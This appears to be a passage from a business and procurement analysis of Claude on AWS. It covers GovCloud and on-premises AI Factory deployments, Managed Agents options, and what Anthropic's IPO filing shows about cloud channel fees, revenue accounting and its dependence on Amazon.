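If a company with a discounted commitment to Anthropic moves its usage to AWS, and "dual" doesn't mean that the usage counts toward both commitments, it might meet its AWS commitment but fall short on the one to Anthropic. It should keep buying directly from Anthropic until Anthropic agrees in writing to count the AWS usage and match the discount.

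## Claude in government regions and in customers' own data centres

Some organisations are barred by law or contract from putting their data in an ordinary AWS region. AWS offers them Claude in GovCloud, a pair of separate US regions for regulated work, and in AWS AI Factories, which are installations inside a customer's own building. Both provide Claude through Bedrock, so AWS runs the model.

### Who can use GovCloud

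AWS sells GovCloud (US) to government agencies, their contractors and companies in regulated industries, and says US citizens operate it. AWS screens new customers and has long required the holder of an account's master credentials to be a US citizen or permanent resident. That rules out the German insurer, though a US subsidiary might qualify.

A more typical customer would be a contractor that makes parts for military aircraft. Its drawings fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), US rules on who may receive weapons and related technical data. Showing a drawing to a foreign engineer can count as an export even if both people are in the United States. In an ordinary region, the contractor would have to consider the nationality of anyone at AWS who might have access to the drawing. GovCloud's staffing mostly removes that concern, but the contractor still has to control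 access among its own employees.

GovCloud customers can't use Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic's own platform. InfoQ (2026) reported at launch that the platform would be available in most of AWS's commercial regions, and Anthropic still directs buyers with federal security requirements to Bedrock.

Classified work needs yet another service. AWS opened Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud in January 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret cloud* (2025). That model is now several generations old, so the announcement is a poor guide to what intelligence agencies can use there today.

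### Claude models in GovCloud

| Model | Available in GovCloud | Special conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | None announced |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | None announced |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Extra rules on retention, review and access |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | None for ordinary use |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | None for ordinary use |
| Mythos 5.2 | 30 November 2026 | Verified public-sector security teams only |

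Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 became available in GovCloud on the same dates as in the commercial regions, so government customers did not have the months-long wait they often expect for new software.

However, a model can be available before it has every security authorisation. In June, AWS (2026) announced FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Level 4 and 5 authorisations for its coding tool Kiro and for new models in Bedrock. Each model is authorised separately. Citing an AWS guide, 송 (2026) reported in *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려* that Sonnet 5 had both the FedRAMP and Impact Level authorisations by October. For Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, AWS listed only FedRAMP Class D, the new name for High. A civilian agency could therefore move to Opus 5.5, while a contractor with Impact Level 5 data had to stay on the older Sonnet 5. AWS told customers to check each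 model's current status, which may have changed in the two months since.

When Fable 5.1 arrived on Bedrock in GovCloud, AWS (2026) wrote that the model carries additional retention and safety review policies wherever it is offered. The contractor can therefore rely on AWS's general description of Bedrock in GovCloud, that it neither stores nor logs customer content, for Opus and Sonnet but not for Fable. Before sending Fable an ITAR drawing, the contractor should ask where AWS would store the record and whether only US persons could review it.

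### Running Claude Code in GovCloud

On 5 October 2026, AWS published a guide to using Claude Code in GovCloud with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads source code, edits files and runs commands. It can run tests and fix failures, search a project's history, resolve conflicts between programmers' changes, and split a large job among subagents.

An administrator first enables the models in the contractor's GovCloud account and grants the engineers permission to call them. Each engineer signs in with short-lived credentials and starts Claude Code. AWS recommends the set-up wizard, in which the engineer chooses Bedrock as the provider, selects a GovCloud region and fixes the model version. Fixing the version is particularly useful in GovCloud because a newer model may lack an authorisation that the old one has. The engineer can instead enter these choices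 as settings on the computer, with the region `us-gov-west-1` and a model name such as `us-gov.anthropic.claude-opus-5-5`.

Both Bedrock endpoints, bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, work with Claude Code. AWS recommends bedrock-runtime to organisations that need an audit trail, since only that endpoint supports Guardrails and the logging of prompts and answers. Bedrock-runtime is also available in both GovCloud regions, whereas AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) listed bedrock-mantle only in US-West. Bedrock-mantle has a few features that bedrock-runtime lacks, such as background inference and tools that run on AWS's side.

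Running the model in GovCloud protects only part of the data's path. Claude Code works with files on the engineer's computer and can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. If an engineer connected it to a commercial bug-tracking service, a controlled drawing could reach that service without passing through an unauthorised AWS region. The contractor therefore has to manage laptops and tool connections as carefully as Bedrock permissions. AWS also cautioned that the method might not suit every organisation or compliance programme.

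### Mythos for public-sector security teams

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* that it was opening Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards against misuse, to approved security teams in GovCloud. Mythos had not been available there before, and GovCloud became the first region where approved customers could use it on ITAR work.

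The account's owner or administrator applies through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which GovCloud customers already had. For those two models, verification presumably relaxes safeguards that block some security work. So Anthropic helps decide who gets access, even though AWS runs the models.

Anthropic's argument for using Mythos in government is that it can help find security flaws that span several systems. Suppose one of a benefits agency's websites reveals which usernames exist, and another lets a visitor guess passwords without limit. A reviewer who checks each site separately might rate both problems as minor, but an attacker could combine them to break into claimants' accounts. A model that reads the code for both sites is more likely to notice the connection.

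The evidence comes from an earlier limited-access programme. Anthropic says some participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. At Booz Allen, a large government contractor in the programme, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, with code in 138 repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen estimated that the job would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

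Anthropic doesn't say that any of this work was done in GovCloud, and the comparison comes from Booz Allen itself. The 129,000 total combines serious and trivial flaws and doesn't show how many the owners repaired. Still, a review of 138 repositories in under two weeks is fast enough that fixing flaws may become an agency's main difficulty. An agency that applies for Mythos should set aside programmers' time for repairs before starting a large search.

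### What the Pentagon's designation means for buyers through AWS

The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which is a problem for defence buyers whichever AWS region they use. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that Claude wouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

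On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

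Neither account settles whether a defence buyer may use Claude if AWS sells and runs it. A buyer could argue that Bedrock reduces the risk the court described, because Anthropic's staff can't reach the machines to alter a running model. But Anthropic trains every version before AWS receives it, so using Bedrock would not address a concern that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a model. Buying through AWS is therefore not a safe way around the designation.

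The Impact Level authorisations don't resolve the matter either, because they concern whether a system is secure enough for a category of data, not whether the department accepts a supplier. The aircraft contractor should get a written answer from its contracting officer before using Claude on a defence contract, and the answer should also cover use by its subcontractors. The contractor should also keep its software able to switch models, since a further ruling could change the answer mid-project.

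Civilian agencies are in a different position because the Pentagon made the designation. Anthropic's November announcement focused on civilian services such as benefit payments, emergency response and public health. A civilian agency would still be wise to ask its lawyers whether any other restriction applies.

### How Claude runs in an AWS AI Factory

AWS introduced AI Factories in December 2025 for companies and governments that want AWS's systems in their own buildings. Customers would use their existing data centre space, power and network connections, and AWS would install and manage the equipment (Amazon, 2025). AWS (2025) estimated that this could save customers months or years over building the same thing themselves.

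Claude joined the service at AWS's re:Invent conference a year later, making Claude models available on a customer's premises for the first time. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) gave the date as 1 December, while Amazon dated its announcement 2 December.

The customer supplies the space and electricity. AWS supplies Trainium chips or Nvidia graphics processors, along with the networking, storage and databases, and operates everything to the standards of its own regions. AWS reserves the computing capacity for one customer or a group the customer chooses, such as several agencies of one government. According to *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026), customers can also agree with AWS on the nationality and security clearance of the people who run the equipment.

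If the insurer had an AI Factory in Cologne, its claims software would call Bedrock in the usual way, but the chips that processed the doctor's letter would be in the insurer's own building, so the letter and the summary wouldn't have to leave it. Employees could also use Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, with the model running on site. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, also lists the ordinary Claude chatbot.

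However, Cornelißen reports that an AI Factory stays connected to the AWS services the customer already uses, and found no description from either company of running one without an outside connection. A military base or power station therefore can't assume that Claude would keep working if its external links failed. Customers also depend on AWS and Anthropic for new models, which arrive when they appear in AWS's regions.

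### Protecting the model and the data

Anthropic doesn't let customers download Claude. Anyone who copied the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run Claude without paying and try to remove its safeguards. An AI Factory puts the weights in a customer's data centre, which is presumably why Anthropic took so long to allow it.

Amazon says that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic. The main protection it describes is Nitro v7, a new version of the hardware that isolates workloads on AWS's servers. Nitro v7 extends Zero Operator Access, AWS's design for preventing its staff from accessing customer data, to Trainium and Nvidia chips. Сизов (2026) reports in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that Amazon gave this hardware as one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement.

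The same isolation probably protects both companies' secrets. If nobody can log in to the machine that runs Claude, AWS's engineers can't read the insurer's letters and the insurer's engineers can't copy the model. But the insurer's staff control the building and the power, so the hardware has to resist people who can physically touch it. AWS faces less of that risk in its own buildings. Cornelißen found no independent test of the protection, and no statement about who owns the weights on site or whether a customer could keep them.

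Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that a US company controls, even if it is stored abroad. AWS could answer that it has no technical means of reading prompts in an AI Factory. Cornelißen points out that the announcements leave unclear how far such a demand could reach. This legal question may matter to a European government as much as the location of the chips. A German regulator might accept an AI Factory because it keeps medical data in Germany, but still object to an American operator.

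AWS must monitor the equipment, and KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* advises buyers to ask what logs and measurements leave the building. A count of failed disks is harmless, but an error report containing part of a prompt would defeat much of the purpose of keeping data on site. Fable's retention rules raise a similar question, because AWS would have to store the record and review flagged prompts somewhere.

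### What AWS has announced, and who is using it

Amazon describes Claude in AI Factories as available now, but buyers still lack basic information:

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Price | Not public; AWS refers buyers to its sales team |
| Countries | No list published |
| Release status | Amazon says "available", without specifying general release or preview |
| Models | Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; access to Fable depends on the country |
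| Working installations with Claude | None confirmed by Amazon |

The last row is easy to miss because Amazon named three well-known organisations: Akbank, a Turkish bank; Forlex, a Brazilian legal technology company; and Petrobras, Brazil's oil company. Wheatley calls Akbank an early adopter already using Claude on site for customer support and risk management. Amazon says only that all three are "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Amazon's version is more reliable, because the company would have had every reason to announce a working installation at Akbank. The three examples show that large regulated companies are interested, but not yet how well the service works.

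Cornelißen also noticed that Amazon named no European customer, so the German insurer should first ask AWS whether it will install Claude in Germany.

Cost is probably the larger obstacle. The insurer's Bedrock bill in the earlier example was about $4,400 a month, and dedicated hardware with AWS staff to run it would almost certainly cost far more. A national bank with millions of customers, or a government that shares one installation among its ministries, could keep the machines busy enough to justify the expense. Several German insurers might also manage this by sharing an AI Factory, which AWS allows for partners within a regulated industry, but they would have to agree on who pays and who gets priority.

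An AI Factory gives its owner better control over data, but Anthropic and AWS can still withdraw a model or change the terms, so it does not suit an organisation that wants control of the model itself. Cornelißen recommends open models to customers who need to continue if a supplier stops serving them. Those customers give up Claude and have to run the model themselves, but no supplier can switch off their copy.

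### Three ways to run Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, in preview since 1 December, is aimed at customers who are content to use AWS's data centres but don't want Anthropic to handle their data. It uses the same kind of harness as Anthropic's hosted service.

If the insurer used it to sort storm claims, AWS would run the harness and the model. Claude's actions, such as opening a claim or running a script, would take place in the insurer's own AWS account. KBY Technologies reports that Bedrock stores the agent's memory and session history. According to oaoage, an administrator can set IAM permissions for each agent and session and follow their activity in CloudTrail and CloudWatch. The terms are the same as for other use of Claude in Bedrock, so the insurer should not need the new agreement that Claude Platform on AWS requires.

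杨 (2026), in *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents*, reports that AWS doesn't charge for the service itself, so customers pay only for the Claude models and AWS resources their agents use. On Anthropic's hosted version, 500 agent hours would cost $40. The saving is small, and the cost of the AWS servers that run the agent's code may cancel it out.

Anthropic had already introduced a third version on 12 November. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which the customer runs the whole service, including the server, its database and the machines on which agents use their tools. The customer can send requests to Claude through Anthropic, Bedrock, Google's or Microsoft's service, or its own gateway.

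| | Anthropic's hosted version | Version for Amazon Bedrock | Self-hosted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the harness | Anthropic | AWS | Customer |
| Who stores session history | Anthropic | AWS | Customer |
| Where tools and code run | Anthropic's sandbox or the customer's | Customer's AWS account | Customer's machines |
| Who runs Claude | Anthropic | AWS | The provider the customer chooses |
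| Status | Beta | Preview | Private beta |

With Anthropic's existing self-hosted sandboxes, the customer runs only the tools, and Anthropic keeps the harness and session history. With the full self-hosted version, the customer stores the history in its own database, and zero data retention covers requests to Claude as it would any others. Anthropic's retention exception for self-hosted agents probably refers to the full version, so an insurer that runs only its own sandbox shouldn't assume it qualifies.

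To control the history itself, the insurer would have to update the server, back up the database and repair both whenever they failed. For a company that already uses Bedrock, AWS's version is easier and also keeps Anthropic from accessing the data. Self-hosting makes more sense for a company that needs its session history in its own building or wants the same agents to work with Claude on more than one cloud.

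### How much of the feature gap remains

The new service fills the largest gap between Bedrock and the Claude Platform. Teams building agents on Bedrock can now start with Anthropic's harness, and their agents can write and run code. Customers making ordinary requests to Claude on Bedrock still have to supply their own software for this.

Ordinary requests still lack web search and the other tools that Anthropic runs. An agent on Bedrock may also need its own search tool, because Anthropic's web search runs on Anthropic's systems, which would be hard to reconcile with AWS's promise that an agent's inputs and outputs stay within AWS.

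The services also differ in when they get new features. Claude Platform on AWS had managed agents on its first day, 11 May, while Bedrock customers waited another 29 weeks for a preview. Some new agent features already reach Claude Platform on AWS late, and they will probably reach Bedrock later still because AWS has to add them to its own service. A company that wants each feature as soon as it appears is still better off with Anthropic's platform, but a bank that takes six months to approve new software may hardly notice the delay.

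Customers with an AI Factory gain less from the preview, because the Bedrock version of Managed Agents runs in AWS's regions. They would have to send their agents' data out of the building or combine the self-hosted version with Claude on site. The combination should be possible in principle, since the self-hosted server can send requests to Bedrock and an AI Factory uses the same Bedrock APIs. It would keep the model, the tools and the session history in one building, as the insurer would need if its regulator required them to stay in Germany. But it would also combine a private beta with a service that has no confirmed installation, so the insurer should ask both companies to demonstrate the setup before planning a project around it.

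## What Anthropic's filing shows about cloud and direct sales

The insurer pays the same list price for its $4,000 of Claude on every route, but the amount Anthropic keeps varies because it pays Amazon and the other cloud companies a fee on the sales they bring in. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, revealed the size of this business. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November.

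### Nearly half of revenue comes through the clouds

Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Reuters, which saw a confidential draft of the filing in September, reported 32% for 2024 and 47% for 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The dollar amounts below are these percentages of the revenue figures in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

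| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Through clouds | All other sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

The share rose quickly until 2025 and then levelled off, so Anthropic's other sales have recently grown about as fast as its cloud sales. But those other sales include subscriptions to the Claude chat product, which people mostly buy directly from Anthropic. Among customers who pay by usage, as the insurer does, the clouds are probably the larger sales channel. *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) puts usage-based revenue at about $13.1 billion in the first half. If nearly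 all cloud sales were usage-based, the clouds handled about 60% of that revenue. The true figure is somewhat lower, because AWS Marketplace also sells Claude Enterprise subscriptions.

Amazon's part of the 48% is unknown because EconoTimes and the accounts of the Reuters report give only a combined figure for the cloud companies. The 2025 figure covered Amazon and Google. Microsoft signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic in November 2025 and now sells Claude too, so the 2026 figure probably covers all three. Amazon's share could therefore have fallen while the combined share stayed flat. In the first half of 2026, Amazon would have sold $3.9 billion of Claude if it made half of the cloud sales, or $5.9 billion if it made three quarters, but the published figures don't favour either estimate.

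Sources also differ on which period the 48% covers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) says January to September, but when ITPro published the article on 28 October, the financial statements in the filing still ended in June. The figure therefore probably covers the first half of the year.

Claude Platform on AWS hardly affects any of these numbers because it was on sale for just over seven weeks of the first half, and many early customers would have spent that time on setup and testing. The 48% mostly measures Bedrock and its equivalents at Google and Microsoft.

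Two customers, which Anthropic didn't name, each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, and the five largest together provided about 25%. Some of these customers may buy through a cloud and others directly. The cloud companies also buy Claude for their own use, so Amazon could be a large customer as well as a sales channel, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

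### What the clouds charge for a sale

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees on $2.16 billion of cloud sales in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar.

Anthropic's figures support this estimate. Anthropic reported that its fees to channel partners rose by $341 million in 2025, according to Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*. If the 2025 total was $351 million, Anthropic paid only about $10 million in 2024, or 8 cents per dollar of cloud sales. That is believable, since it spent $43 million on all sales, marketing and partnerships that year.

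But the 2025 rate of 16 cents per dollar looks out of date. In the first half of 2026, channel fees were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's whole sales, marketing and partnerships budget was only $120 million in that earlier period, so the increase is close to total fees. Dividing $2.7 billion by $7.8 billion of cloud sales gives about 35 cents per dollar, more than double the old rate.

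This estimate assumes that the clouds received all the fees. Other channel partners, such as consultancies, may have received some, but the $100 million that Anthropic initially committed to its partner network for 2026 is far too small to explain the increase. Reuters found the clouds' distribution fees in the sales and marketing total, which Anthropic says consists primarily of fees to channel partners. Haranas writes that the total leaves out spending on cloud providers, which would undermine the estimate, but the passage Haranas cites is about computing capacity, a different cost.

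Press reports before the filing had described AWS's cut as a share of profit, which would explain a rising fee even if the contracts hadn't changed. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% in a year, while revenue rose fourteenfold. These figures imply that serving $100 of sales cost about $88 in the first half of 2025 and $15 a year later. Profit before other expenses therefore rose from $12 to $85, and a cloud company that took 40% of it would have received about $5 in the first period and $34 in the second.

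The 40% is an illustrative figure chosen because it fits, and Anthropic's average costs may differ from its costs on AWS. A rise in fee rates would produce the same totals. Anthropic told investors that its sales costs could change with the terms of its distribution agreements, but the published accounts don't give those terms for any individual cloud. The 16 cents is therefore a reasonable average for Amazon and Google in 2025, but a poor estimate of what AWS charges now.

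Amazon earns more than the fee from a Bedrock sale. Anthropic counts the infrastructure for serving customers through partner channels among its own computing costs, so it appears to pay both for running Claude and for the fee on the sale.

### A $100 sale under gross and net accounting

Anthropic uses gross accounting for cloud sales, recording the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud provider's fee as an expense. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that US accounting rules permit both this method and net accounting, which records only the amount left after the fee as revenue.

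The table breaks down a $100 sale, using the 2025 fee and the higher estimate for 2026. The assumed cost of running Claude is $15 on every route, which is the average for the first half of 2026.

| | Direct sale | Cloud sale with a 16% fee | Cloud sale with a 35% fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue under gross accounting | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue under net accounting | $100 | $84 | $65 |
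| Fee to the cloud company | $0 | $16 | $35 |
| Cost of running Claude | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Left for Anthropic under either method | $85 | $69 | $50 |

Net accounting would reduce Anthropic's revenue without changing its profit, and investors often value a fast-growing company as a multiple of its revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been about $4.2 billion instead of $4.6 billion, or 8% less. For the first half of 2026, it would have been about $13.6 billion instead of $16.3 billion, or 17% less.

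The method also affects how large the clouds' share of revenue appears. Their share of gross revenue, which is what customers spend, rose slightly from 47% to 48%, but net of fees it would have fallen from about 43% to 38%. After fees, Anthropic depends more on its direct sales than the gross figure suggests.

Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and its staff that gross accounting inflated Anthropic's reported revenue by billions of dollars. That would be wrong for 2025, when the fees came to only $351 million, but it is plausible for the annualised figures Anthropic was publicising by then. Futurum Group puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue above $47 billion in late May. If 48% of that came through clouds, the fees would be $3.6 billion a year at 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales, or $7.9 billion at 35 cents.

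Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules and counts the full amount because it is the principal in the sale. A principal controls a service before the customer receives it, while an agent only arranges for someone else to provide it. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and delivers the service.

The argument for gross accounting is strongest for Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the model, sets the price, measures usage and contracts with the customer, while AWS does little more than process payments and control access. The argument is harder to make for Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, answers requests and sets its own regional prices. Gross accounting is still defensible there because Anthropic is the seller of record for its models, customers accept its terms, and it appears to bear the cost of serving them. However, comparing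 Anthropic with a company that reports net revenue requires subtracting the fees first.

Treating the end customer as its own customer may also have spared Anthropic a disclosure. US companies must report how much revenue comes from any single customer that provides 10% or more of the total. If Anthropic counted Amazon as the buyer of the Claude usage that AWS sells, Amazon would very likely pass that threshold, and investors would know its share. Because Anthropic counts the insurer as the customer, the rule doesn't require a figure for Amazon.

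### Who holds the contract and collects the money

Anthropic told investors that it sells through cloud providers by forming "direct contractual relationships with our customers" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). This description is accurate, but it makes the sales routes sound more alike than they are.

| | Direct Claude API | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude in Amazon Bedrock |
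| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract for using Claude | With Anthropic | With Anthropic, plus an AWS Marketplace subscription | With AWS, plus Anthropic's terms for its models |
| Who answers support calls | Anthropic | AWS for the gateway, Anthropic for the model | AWS, which runs the service |
| Who has detailed usage data | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS has access logs and billing totals | AWS, which may pass usage data to Anthropic |
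| Who collects payment | Anthropic | AWS | AWS |

If the insurer uses Bedrock, it has accepted Anthropic's terms but may never have spoken to anyone at the company, whereas on Claude Platform on AWS it has an Anthropic representative.

Usage data is probably the most valuable part of that relationship. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. A supplier that grows this way gains a lot from seeing which customers are close to their limits and which tools they have started to use. If the insurer's claims team doubled its traffic after a storm and began testing managed agents on Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic would see both within hours and could offer a larger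 contract. On Bedrock, AWS would see the traffic first and could instead suggest one of its own tools.

AWS collects customers' payments on both AWS routes. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and its cloud partners were responsible for collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow, even though it has contracts with the customers.

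The clouds accounted for 60% of Anthropic's unpaid bills but 47% of its sales. This doesn't necessarily mean that they pass on money slowly, because Anthropic's other sales included most of its subscriptions, which customers usually pay for in advance. Subscriptions came to $789 million, according to 智通财经's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026). The roughly $545 million that the clouds had yet to collect was about 25% of the year's cloud sales, while the $364 million that Anthropic was collecting itself was 15% of its other sales. Without the subscriptions, the direct figure rises to about 22%. Cloud sales may also have grown faster towards the end of the year, which would leave more recent invoices unpaid.

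So the receivables are better evidence of who controls the money than of late payment. This control matters because Amazon is also one of Anthropic's lenders. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that Amazon couldn't convert into shares without exceeding its 12% ownership cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the repayment from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

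Zinner doesn't say whether those agreements include the ones for Bedrock or AWS Marketplace. If they do, Amazon could keep Claude customers' payments until it had recovered the loan. Anthropic would owe that money anyway, but it would lose some control over when it paid, and it might be without the cash in a quarter when it had to pay other suppliers.

### Does the platform extend Anthropic's direct sales?

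Claude Platform on AWS can be read as Anthropic's direct sales business run through the customer's AWS account, and most of the evidence supports this reading. Anthropic deals with these customers much as it does with direct ones, and the AWS login, invoice and spending commitment remove reasons not to buy. Anthropic told investors that cloud providers' sales networks let it reach existing cloud customers on a scale that a single company would struggle to match.

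Anthropic pays a fee for that reach. It still gains from a new customer, keeping $50 to $69 of a $100 sale after the fee and serving costs, on the assumptions in the earlier table. But when a direct customer switches to AWS, Anthropic earns $16 to $35 less per $100 of sales. To make up for every $100 of direct sales that moves to AWS, it needs $70 of new sales there at a 35% fee, or $23 at a 16% fee.

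These sums use the same AWS fee for both routes, but AWS may charge less for Claude Platform on AWS, since Anthropic does more of the work. Neither company has published the rate.

Direct customers have some reasons not to move to AWS, since they would need a second Anthropic organisation and would lose fast mode. Those most likely to move are struggling to use up a large AWS commitment, and they tend to be big companies. If the insurer's parent group spent $4 million a year with Anthropic directly and moved all of that spending to AWS, Anthropic could lose between $640,000 and $1.4 million a year in fees without selling any more Claude.

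Anthropic might still accept that if it would otherwise lose the account. Herrera and Kahn report that much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. A finance director with unused AWS money could tell the claims department to try a different model on Bedrock. Anthropic would then lose the whole $4 million instead of just the fee.

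### Does it take customers from Bedrock?

Since May, Bedrock customers who want Anthropic's hosted tools have had a clear reason to move to the Claude Platform on AWS, and AWS steers startups towards it. New agent projects that would once have started on Bedrock have probably gone to the platform instead.

No published number shows how many customers have moved from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS. Sales through both count toward the same 48% combined cloud share, so a move between them doesn't change it. Anthropic measures the platform's usage itself, so it must know how many have moved. For outsiders to see the shift, Anthropic would need to publish the platform's revenue separately, ideally with the number of customers who had used Bedrock before.

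AWS would still earn money after such a move, because it collects the bill on both routes and presumably takes a fee on both. Anthropic also runs new workspaces on AWS infrastructure, so AWS earns money from the computing. But AWS would be less close to the customer. A company that builds on Bedrock often adds Guardrails, Knowledge Bases and other AWS products, while one that builds on Claude Platform on AWS is more likely to add Anthropic's web search and code execution.

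The preview of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock suggests that AWS wants to keep these customers on its own service. Anthropic built that version, so it doesn't seem set on moving every customer off Bedrock. Both companies are better off when a customer stays with Claude through either route than when the customer switches to another model.

Some work will stay on Bedrock, such as the German insurer's medical claims and the projects of US agencies with FedRAMP requirements. The platform will most likely take new projects from Bedrock but leave most of its regulated work there. Customers' needs support that prediction, but no sales data does yet.

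### The $110 billion commitment and dependence on Amazon

The platform may also have a drawback for Anthropic, because it ties the company more closely to a competitor. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic, brings it customers, collects their payments and develops its own models. Amazon had also invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June, according to EconoTimes.

Anthropic's largest tie to Amazon is the computing contract. According to the filing, the ten-year commitment announced in April requires Anthropic to spend at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Zinner explains that if Anthropic spends less, it must pay the difference, with certain adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can end the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

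The minimum averages $11 billion a year over the ten-year contract. That is more than twice Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but only about a third of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Sacra's *Anthropic* gives as $33.2 billion. Anthropic can afford the minimum at its present size. The later years of the contract are riskier, because its customers haven't committed for as long. At the end of September, they had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver. That would cover the average AWS minimum for about 15 months, if Anthropic had no other bills.

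It has many others. Amazon's is the second largest of the three big cloud minimums:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports these amounts from the November amendment, which raised Google's amount and left Amazon's unchanged. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments of all kinds total about $895.4 billion, and Amazon's minimum is about an eighth of that. Anthropic also told investors that it manages its computing as a single pool and can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic is better described as dependent on several suppliers than on Amazon alone.

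Long commitments also save money. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments. That computing cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that had avoided long contracts to stay independent of Amazon would have paid those higher prices for much more of its computing.

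The minimum also changes the economics of selling through AWS. Once Anthropic has to pay for AWS capacity whether or not it uses it, running another customer's requests on spare capacity costs little extra. If new workspaces on Claude Platform on AWS draw on that capacity, each sale helps Anthropic use what it has already bought. This is an advantage in a slow year, but it disappears when capacity is short, as it was in the third quarter.

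The risks Anthropic lists in its filing are more worrying than the size of the contract. The company warned investors that relying on a few partners and suppliers could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to computing. It also said that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate computing and how hard they promote Claude.

Claude Platform on AWS lets Amazon see more of Anthropic's pricing. If the insurer negotiates a discount directly with Anthropic, Amazon may not know about it. If it receives the same discount as a private offer, the offer goes through AWS Marketplace, where AWS handles the price and the invoices. After enough large offers, Amazon could work out roughly how far Anthropic will cut its prices to win a bank or an insurer. That would help Amazon staff who sell its own competing models, unless AWS keeps such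 data from that part of the business. The accounts of the filing don't describe any such barrier.

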